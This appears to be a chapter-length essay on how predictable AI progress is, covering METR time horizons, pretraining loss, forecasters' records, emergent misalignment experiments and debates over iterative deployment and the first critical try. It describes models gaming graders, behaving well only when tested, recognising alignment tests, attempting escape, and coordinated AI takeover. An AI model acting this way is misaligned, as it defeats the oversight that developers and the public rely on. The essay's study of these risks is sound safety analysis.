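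The horizon doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and every three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. This apparent acceleration is uncertain because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, leaving few that could show where it would fail. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could have lengthened to eight months or shortened to about six weeks. Lee placed Opus 4.6 above the earlier trend line, whereas *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* placed it within the existing trend.

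The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends a straight line from the shorter tasks may overestimate progress on the longer ones.

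METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), summarises the current state of the measure. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Forecasts of the time horizon apply mainly to tasks whose answers a computer can check.

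### The trend breaks of 2026

A trend can also change speed, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well trend-fitting works when it does. For each of four measures of capability, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier data, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It then scored the curves on later data, mainly from the following six months. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best fit for these was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

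Several other accelerating curves fit the data about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. Nobody could have drawn the trend line for reasoning models before such models existed. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

The sharpest break came in pre-training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A scaling law implies that the fall should gradually slow if computing power grows steadily. The difference matters for planning because Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years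 at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Part of the contrast may come from how OpenAI measured loss. GPT-4o used a new system that divided text into longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, progress after GPT-4 would look slower than it was. This could help explain why loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the system again. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of measurement.

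OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. More specifically, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that a model from about March 2026 then combined the gains from two years of ordinary research. If so, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up this backlog. If AI's contributions to research are the main cause, the fall could continue or even speed up. Both explanations fit the graph, but the losses of 2027 models should help distinguish them.

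METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used access to internal data to examine whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. METR concluded that they were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

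METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also said the estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

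Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The three companies may really have been advancing at different rates, but they also measured different things, and OpenAI's figures cover only pre-training.

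Few people had forecast the speed-up at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The public models alone could be read as showing one sudden improvement followed by progress at the old rate, and the faster trend became clear only when METR included unreleased models.

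### The forecasters' record

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions about AI benchmarks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the resolved questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four of them, and AI experts had given 24.6%. Both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters missed by more, despite their better record on other subjects. They tend to assume that change will be slow, which has served them well in politics and economics but made their forecasts worse here.

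The institute's newer expert panel has a shorter track record. In spring 2026, it forecast a value for METR's 80% time horizon that was close to the actual result, but expected it far too late. METR published that result while the survey was still open, and it already represented nearly nine tenths of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and soon becoming superhuman. Its many dated predictions make it unusually easy to grade. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

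Outsiders had noticed the shortfall earlier, in August 2025, when readers of tdo's thread pointed out that *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, by the end of that month. The best score was about 75%, up from 64% when the scenario appeared, so models had made roughly half of the predicted gain. Another reader noted that one of the curves in *AI 2027* put the 80% time horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. In April 2026, the longest was only an hour and a half.

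How accurate the scenario looks for 2026 depends on the measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the scenario with the tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google, and finds the scenario's time horizons more than a hundred times too long. Both findings can be true, because AI can speed up research by helping people with many short tasks. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain came from this kind of help.

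Forecasters have since revised their dates, some by years. In February 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa described a simple model, listed in METR's *Notes*, that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. After METR's November report, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all" (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). A sceptic quoted in the same article replied that the report "is missing too much".

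*Quickly, There's No Time* observes that small changes in acceleration can shift a forecast date dramatically, which helps explain such large revisions. A milestone eight years away at the old pace would take about six years at 1.3 times that pace, four at twice and less than three at three times. METR considers all three speedups plausible for Anthropic. If the pace started at twice the old one and doubled at the end of each year, the milestone would take two and a quarter years. Nobody knows how long the milestone would take at the old pace either, so a forecaster can make reasonable assumptions throughout and still be wrong by years.

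### Mathematics

Mathematics allows an unusually clear comparison of forecast and outcome, because forecasters recorded probabilities before the results came in.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | In 2022, superforecasters gave 2.3% and AI experts 8.6% for 2025 | AI systems reached it in July 2025 |
| Solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | In 2025, the median expert gave about 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040 | Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

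If the Millennium question resolves as "yes", a forecast of 20% for 2030 will get a Brier score of (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, where 0 is perfect. Dan Mayland's 40% will get 0.36. Both are worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get. One surprise wouldn't show that 20% was unreasonable, but the tournament's forecasts for the Olympiad were also too low.

Their starting point may have contributed to the error. Mayland began with how rarely people had solved these problems, which is a sensible reference class for human attempts but gave no indication of how AI would do. In early 2025, Hassabis said a solution might be a year and a half away. His estimate was only a few months too early, although another company's model found the solution. An insider with a stake in the answer therefore did better than the panel, but a single success is weak evidence for trusting insiders in general, given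 how far *AI 2027* overestimated progress in 2025.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. According to Pachocki, the groundbreaking results began once it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and then followed one after another. A forecaster extrapolating from the earlier results would probably have expected little, and even with an exact prediction of the loss would still have needed to know what mathematics a model with that loss could do. Pachocki now thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027. He does not know which abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

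### Which quantities were predictable

| Quantity | How far ahead | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, with the same training methods | Up to 10,000 times more computing power | Very accurate for GPT-4 |
| Loss by calendar date | Unreliable even a year ahead | Changed speed in February 2026 |
| Scores on tasks that smaller models can partly do | Up to 1,000 times more computing power, sometimes further | Good for some tasks, but most do not scale predictably |
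| Time horizons and general indices | About six months | Direction usually right, growth rate uncertain |
| The date of a particular new ability | No reliable range | Missed by years in mathematics |

Theory and forecasting can therefore reduce uncertainty about loss in advance, but they only partly reduce uncertainty about capability. Forecasters did worst at predicting when new abilities would arrive, which is what governments most need to know to prepare. Governments can still prepare for a range of dates, and the record suggests making that range wide in both directions, since forecasters in the tournament underestimated progress and *AI 2027* overestimated it.

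Very few forecasts of how models will behave can be checked against results. Pachocki has made a general prediction that models with lower loss will more often recognise when they are being tested. METR reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, from capability tests. But no developer has published a curve that uses small models to predict how often a large one will break into another company's computers.

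## The case for learning by building

OpenAI and Anthropic have argued since 2023 that the way to find out how AI systems will behave is to build them in steps, test each one, and use the results to make the next one safer.

### The companies' argument

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that ideas that seem right in theory often play out more strangely in practice, and that most expert predictions about AI had so far been wrong. The company therefore planned to release weaker systems first and learn from them, to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". Gradual release would also give the public and governments time to adapt while the stakes were still fairly low.

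This plan rests on a view of AI progress that OpenAI explained in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI that is generally smarter than people, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, people could prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI says it did in 2019 when it held back its GPT-2 model. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which can teach people about the next. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. He says in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, so it was already learning step by step.

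Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues more generally that researchers rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study, and that there are too many possible AI systems and failures to explore "from the armchair alone". Theorists may worry about problems that never arise and miss others that do. For example, researchers long worried that neural networks might get stuck during training at local minima, settings that no small change can improve even though much better ones exist, but this turned out to matter far less than they had feared. They were surprised, however, that tiny changes to an image could make a network misidentify it.

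Anthropic accepts that a preference for experiments does not by itself require the most powerful models, but it gives other reasons for using them. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on them could provide convincing evidence of the danger.

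Neither company sets out its argument as a list, but it depends on four premises:

1. Theory alone cannot settle how these systems will behave.
2. Failures show themselves early, in systems too weak to do the worst damage.
3. People can survive the early failures and correct them.
4. Lessons from one system carry over to real use and to the next system.

Someone can accept that theory is not enough and still reject learning by building. If early failures are hidden or fatal, or if their lessons do not carry over to later systems, the limits of theory are a reason not to build. Both companies admit some doubt about this. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

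### How the companies applied it in 2026

In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), who runs OpenAI, described iterative deployment as one of the most important things the company had figured out, though not its only safety strategy. He expected AI's behaviour to become harder to predict as it advanced, and took this as a reason to keep releasing systems gradually and learning from them. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, gave another reason to build. They believe researchers will need AI systems as collaborators to make enough progress on alignment. But researchers would then have to rely on AI systems while still trying to find out how reliable they are.

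OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied behaviour in smaller ones, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. In late September it delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

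Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for the whole industry to slow down. In an essay quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), he wrote that his company had looked for a "middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly fast, but that over the past few months he had become convinced of the need for "even more prudence". Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that he thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment research.

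The companies still learn by building, since small training runs and contained tests are experiments on real systems. But they now want more evidence before each step and rely less on what they can learn after it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, reflects this. It starts with containing models during research, then covers alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the models, and ends with safeguards for the public release.

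### Bad code and hostile opinions

The most direct evidence that theory is not enough comes from experiments whose results experts did not expect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders or gave dangerous advice. It gave such misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave none on the eight questions.

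Two comparisons helped identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example requested it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant gave bad code to users who had not asked for it.

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Their ratings are better evidence of surprise than a claim made afterwards, although they are not probabilities.

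An OpenAI team (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) then looked for an explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reproduced the effect and found that training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance also caused it. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank in its suggestions. Rewarding wrong answers through reinforcement learning also produced the effect. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so the team suspected that the model already had a general pattern of bad behaviour that was easy to trigger.

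To find this pattern, the team used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into millions of components. One of them was most active on text spoken by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this component made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the retrained models less misaligned. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, and that rewarding one kind of bad behaviour strengthens a whole character who would behave that way. Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to undo almost all of the misalignment.

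This explanation came out of the experiment, and it then gave earlier warning of misalignment than the tests did. The "toxic" component became more active when as few as 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still passed every misalignment test. The tests began to detect a problem only when the share of bad examples reached about 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The theory is still far from complete. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined 12 openly available models and found the effect consistently in only two, with larger models affected more. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examined eight models with thirteen sets of training data and found no clear relationship with size. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data, including the length of the answers. A developer planning a larger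 model would most want to know whether larger models are more vulnerable, but researchers still disagree about this almost two years after the discovery.

Emergent misalignment shows that researchers could not use the theories they had in early 2025 to predict how a model would behave after a small change in training, though it does not rule out a theory that could. The discovery did not require a new, more powerful model. GPT-4o was already on sale, and one of the other teams that Wang and colleagues cite produced the effect in a model with only 14 billion parameters. The discovery is therefore better evidence for testing AI systems than for building stronger ones.

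### Programmers who thought they were faster

Experts have also been wrong about what AI does for the people who use it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a randomised trial by METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools. The effect is

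S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. For work that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result were as follows:

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
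| Measured time | 119 |

Every group was wrong about both the direction and the size of the effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, so the slowdown may have been small, but a time saving of a quarter or more was very unlikely. The researchers considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Several of these involved the setting, in which people who knew their projects well worked on large bodies of code with strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other kinds of work or to later AI models.

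The fourth row of the table complicates the case for learning from deployment. These programmers had used the tools on their own work, and still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. They learned less from using the tools than they would have from a controlled comparison. A company that releases a model and collects its users' impressions could draw the wrong conclusions from them.

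The trial used AI tools from February to June 2025, and its result was soon out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten programmers from the first trial (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real savings were probably larger.

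The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without. Suppose a programmer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the programmer holds back every task that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be zero. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

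METR then surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). When respondents were asked about the value of their work instead of its speed, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR is cautious about these figures because the programmers in its first trial had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. Its own staff, who knew this, gave the lowest estimates of any group. AI probably did speed up programmers by early 2026, but nobody had a good measurement of how much. The trial had corrected a mistaken belief that both theory and experience supported, but its result was out of date in less than a year, and the improvement in AI that made it obsolete also made the trial harder to repeat.

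### Two nuclear calculations

AI has little established theory, so it may be unfair to judge theory by how well AI experts predict. The physicists who designed nuclear weapons had much better theories. They got one important calculation right but still got another badly wrong.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and make more nitrogen fuse. Before the first test in July 1945, Hans Bethe and others calculated that this would not happen. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller (1946), sets out the reasoning. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy as radiation. Even with assumptions that favoured ignition, the three physicists found that the losses were greater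 at every temperature. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

The second calculation concerned Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, which fuses easily, but assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. A fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium and release another neutron. This provided extra fuel for fusion and more neutrons to split the bomb's uranium. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that year.

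The physicists needed to know less to rule out a burning atmosphere than to predict the size of an explosion. For the first, they needed only an upper limit on the heating and a lower limit on the losses, so they could allow for their ignorance by making pessimistic assumptions. The prediction required a complete list of the reactions that mattered, and they had left one out. The missing row in the hospital example was the same kind of omission, because the engineers had not considered that a model might be reliable only in tests.

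Physicists could also have found the missing reaction without a full-scale test, by firing fast neutrons at a small sample of lithium-7 in a laboratory. But a full-scale test was no way to check the calculation about the atmosphere, because nobody would have survived to correct an error.

The premise that theory alone cannot settle how a system will behave is therefore false as a general rule, because theory can settle some questions when it gives a limit with plenty of room for error. The premise does hold for AI behaviour at present, because nobody has found anything like the energy balance in the air. No known law limits how often a model will deceive people, whatever it has learned in training. If somebody finds one, developers could answer some questions about behaviour without building the system.

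### Whether a theory of minds must come first

Nate Soares agrees that nobody can predict how these systems will behave, and concludes that people should stop building stronger ones. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he complains that AI researchers have largely given up trying to understand minds, and instead train enormous networks without knowing how they work. He thinks that without a real science of artificial minds, humanity has little chance of controlling AI smarter than people.

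In the science Soares describes, researchers could write small programs by hand that do some of what trained models do, and could identify a model's strange weaknesses before anybody stumbled on them. Several teams would have competing theories of how AI would change as it grew. A government could then license a more capable system only if its developer understood the current one in detail and could explain why the next step would not be catastrophic. Soares expects that without such theories, officials would face many claims (that a model rarely says bad words, or that it failed a test of deception) and be unable to tell which ones matter.

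He does not think developing this science would be safe either. Researchers who work out how a model works will also see how to make it more capable, probably before they see how to control it, so he would rather stop altogether than pause for more research. He adds that any theory would have to work on the first critical try, the first time a failure would be unrecoverable. That requirement is also the main objection to trial and error.

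Soares does make one theoretical prediction about behaviour. He expects AI systems to pursue things that happened to accompany reward during training instead of what their developers wanted, much as evolution selected people for having descendants and produced people who love ice cream. Emergent misalignment loosely fits this prediction, since training on insecure code changed the model's opinions about humanity. But his theory doesn't specify which unintended traits will appear, so a developer could not have used it to predict that a model trained on insecure code would praise Nazis.

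A commenter replied that it is strange to think AI became less scientific once there were working systems to study. The commenter's example was the Wright brothers, who began with the accepted theory of wings, found much of it wrong, and collected their own data. In 1901 they tested about 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and they learned to steer with gliders before adding an engine. The commenter said they could solve the problem of control only once they had a glider good enough to practise on.

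The history supports the claim that a theory needs something real to study. It gives less support to building the most powerful version, because the Wrights learned most of what they needed from model wings and slow gliders, and a crash endangered only the pilot. Soares also allows for studying real systems. He imagines a world that has halted progress in capabilities while researchers figure out how existing AI systems work.

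The remaining disagreement is over whether researchers can learn enough from existing systems. In 2023, Anthropic could argue that the most serious problems might appear only near human level and that no such system was available to study. That argument is weaker now, because researchers have models that prove famous theorems and agents that have broken into outside companies, and they don't understand either very well. Anyone who wants to build stronger systems for the sake of safety has to explain what researchers would learn from them that they can't learn from the present ones.

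## When trial and error fails

Trial and error works only if failures show up early and people can survive and correct them. Either condition can hold without the other. A factory can run for years with a fault that nobody notices, and a ship's crew may know exactly where the hole is but be unable to stop the ship from sinking.

### How the cycle breaks down

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes several ways this cycle could fail for AI.

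The first is a sudden jump in capability. If an AI system goes from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful in one step, its design has to be right before anybody has seen such a system. Such a jump threatens survival because people might see a failure clearly and still be unable to undo it. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic in 2026 was far smaller than the jump Wentworth has in mind.

Deception could hide failures. A system with aims of its own might behave well while people are watching so that they release it. The model in the hospital example that was reliable only in tests would be a case of this.

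Wentworth thinks that jumps and deception get most of the attention, but that a simpler problem is at least as likely. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon learn to make the software fail silently. He argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, similarly fixes some problems and makes others harder to see, even if the model does not intend this.

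Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers and its graders catch 900 of them. Training replaces 600 of those 900 with right answers and the other 300 with wrong answers that look right. The graders now find no errors. The model has improved, since it gives only 400 wrong answers, but the graders miss all 400, compared with 100 before training.

Training may obscure a model's reasoning more when developers apply it more heavily. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, described two relevant studies on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. In one, training models to be more consistent made their written reasoning harder to follow. The other used a much lighter form of this training and avoided the problem.

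One objection to Wentworth is that companies routinely reward people for hiding problems, and humanity has survived. He replies that humanity has survived only because it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology. If so, hidden problems can wipe out humanity only if the technology is powerful enough, and limiting what a system can do protects people even from faults they have not found.

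People may also not know what to look for. In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator works perfectly, and its owner publishes the plans. Nobody thought to ask the AI whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, and it would have said yes. At first the problem is that nobody sees the danger, but once the plans are public nobody can recall them, and the danger becomes a threat to survival.

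The owner could have asked the AI which questions to ask. Wentworth doubts that this would be enough, and compares the owner to a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. One AI tells the lord that the powder will explode. Another tells him that the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, however long they argue. He could make some powder himself, but he would be following a recipe he does not understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust. This is a good objection to relying on advice, but a weaker one to relying on tests. Throwing a pinch of the powder on a fire would settle the question safely, just as testing a small sample of lithium-7 could have corrected the Castle Bravo calculation. Such a test would mislead the lord only if small amounts behaved differently from large ones.

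Some harms take years to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but no short laboratory test could have shown what decades of exposure would do to people's intelligence and behaviour. Wentworth's account simplifies the history, because workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924 and doctors warned about exhaust fumes soon afterwards. Governments also eventually banned the fuel, so people did survive the mistake and correct it. Wentworth worries that AI could have a stronger effect of this kind, making people less able to notice what was happening to them.

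Lastly, some goals cannot be measured. Wentworth quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who points out that a campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob cannot learn that way whether electing Alice would help create the society he wants. Similarly, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than crimes it prevented, and it can lower the count by discouraging reports. People can respond with better measures, such as surveys of victims. Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while, until the systems become too complicated for people to see what has gone wrong.

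All of these mechanisms except the sudden jump hide a failure or delay its discovery, so better ways of examining AI systems could help with most of Wentworth's list. They would help less with a sudden jump, which people would need to prepare for by limiting the system's power in advance.

### Where to spend the effort

Wentworth argues that if trial and error can make AI safe, people will probably survive anyway, so researchers should concentrate on the futures in which it fails. This advice is about where extra work would make a difference. It could be good advice even if failure were unlikely, so it isn't evidence that trial and error will fail.

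Whether Wentworth's advice is good depends on how likely each kind of future is and how much work can improve the chance of survival in it. The benefit of the work is the product of the two. Suppose trial and error has a 50% chance of working. If survival is already 99% likely when it works, more effort on those futures can add at most half a percentage point to the overall chance of survival. Work that raises survival from 5% to 8% in futures where trial and error fails adds 1.5 points, so Wentworth is right to favor it. But if survival is only 80% likely when trial and error works, and more effort could raise that to 90%, the gain is 5 points, which is more than the 1.5 points from working on the other futures.

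The second set of numbers is at least as plausible. Even a workable method needs people to run the tests and companies to accept delays when the results are bad. The split between futures where trial and error works and futures where it fails is also too sharp, since fields differ by degrees in how quickly and clearly mistakes show up. A reliable way to detect deception would turn some of Wentworth's bad futures into good ones. He would presumably welcome research on this, but much of it is trial and error on present models.

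### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that most of the danger from AI comes from having to succeed on the first critical try, when people could not recover from a failure. Researchers can gather information from weaker systems, but they cannot learn from a bad enough mistake with an AI powerful enough to kill everyone.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes a critical try, where failure would leave no chance to learn from the error, from other ideas that people confuse with it. A critical try is frightening only if failure is reasonably likely. For example, sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might be poisoned, but nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely.

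People also learn from failures that do not kill everyone. For example, a company might catch an AI trying to escape and study how and why it tried. People sometimes succeed at something very complicated the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in situations that are similar enough but less dangerous. Apollo 9 tested the lander in orbit around the Earth, and Apollo 10 flew it to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. Carlsmith thinks the real worry about AI is that no safe rehearsal would be similar enough. This is a separate claim, which the phrase "first critical try" does not prove.

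Carlsmith links the critical try to AI systems having a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds of such advantage.

| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other AI agents | Keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any single agent |
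| Coordination | Several agents working together | Relying less on AI agents to restrain one another, or stopping them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents that all seek power within a short time, without coordinating | Hardest to prevent, because cutting off communication is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents that all seek power over a longer time, without coordinating | Noticing and correcting each case before the next |

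Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system ever has a unilateral advantage. If power stays spread over many systems, an error in one of them need not be fatal, and no single release has to be a critical try. But defence against a superhuman hacker may require a superhuman defender. People would then depend on many powerful AI agents, which might be able to take over together. The agents might also turn on people at about the same time without any agreement, if a war or a natural disaster gave them all an opportunity. Spreading power therefore makes a fault in one system less likely to be fatal, but leaves people exposed to faults that many systems share, which are quite plausible when companies train their models by similar methods.

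The critical try may have no clear beginning. Carlsmith notes that the probability of an attempted takeover succeeding could rise gradually from one system to the next. People might not know that they had reached the dangerous stage. One commenter added that people could lose control before any AI had a decisive advantage, if research and business became too fast for humans to make the decisions.

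### The version in Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the critical try central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into the periods before and after an AI becomes able to kill everyone. Researchers must find and test their safety methods in the first period, but those methods must still work in the second, when conditions have changed and an error is final. In September 2026, Soares restated their conclusion in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, writing that if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build AI smarter than people, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies.

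This view allows for visible failures. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that AI systems already try to escape in laboratories but are nowhere near succeeding. He regards these attempts as warning signs of strange drives that would be fatal in much smarter systems. He disputes that people will understand the warnings well enough to correct the cause in time.

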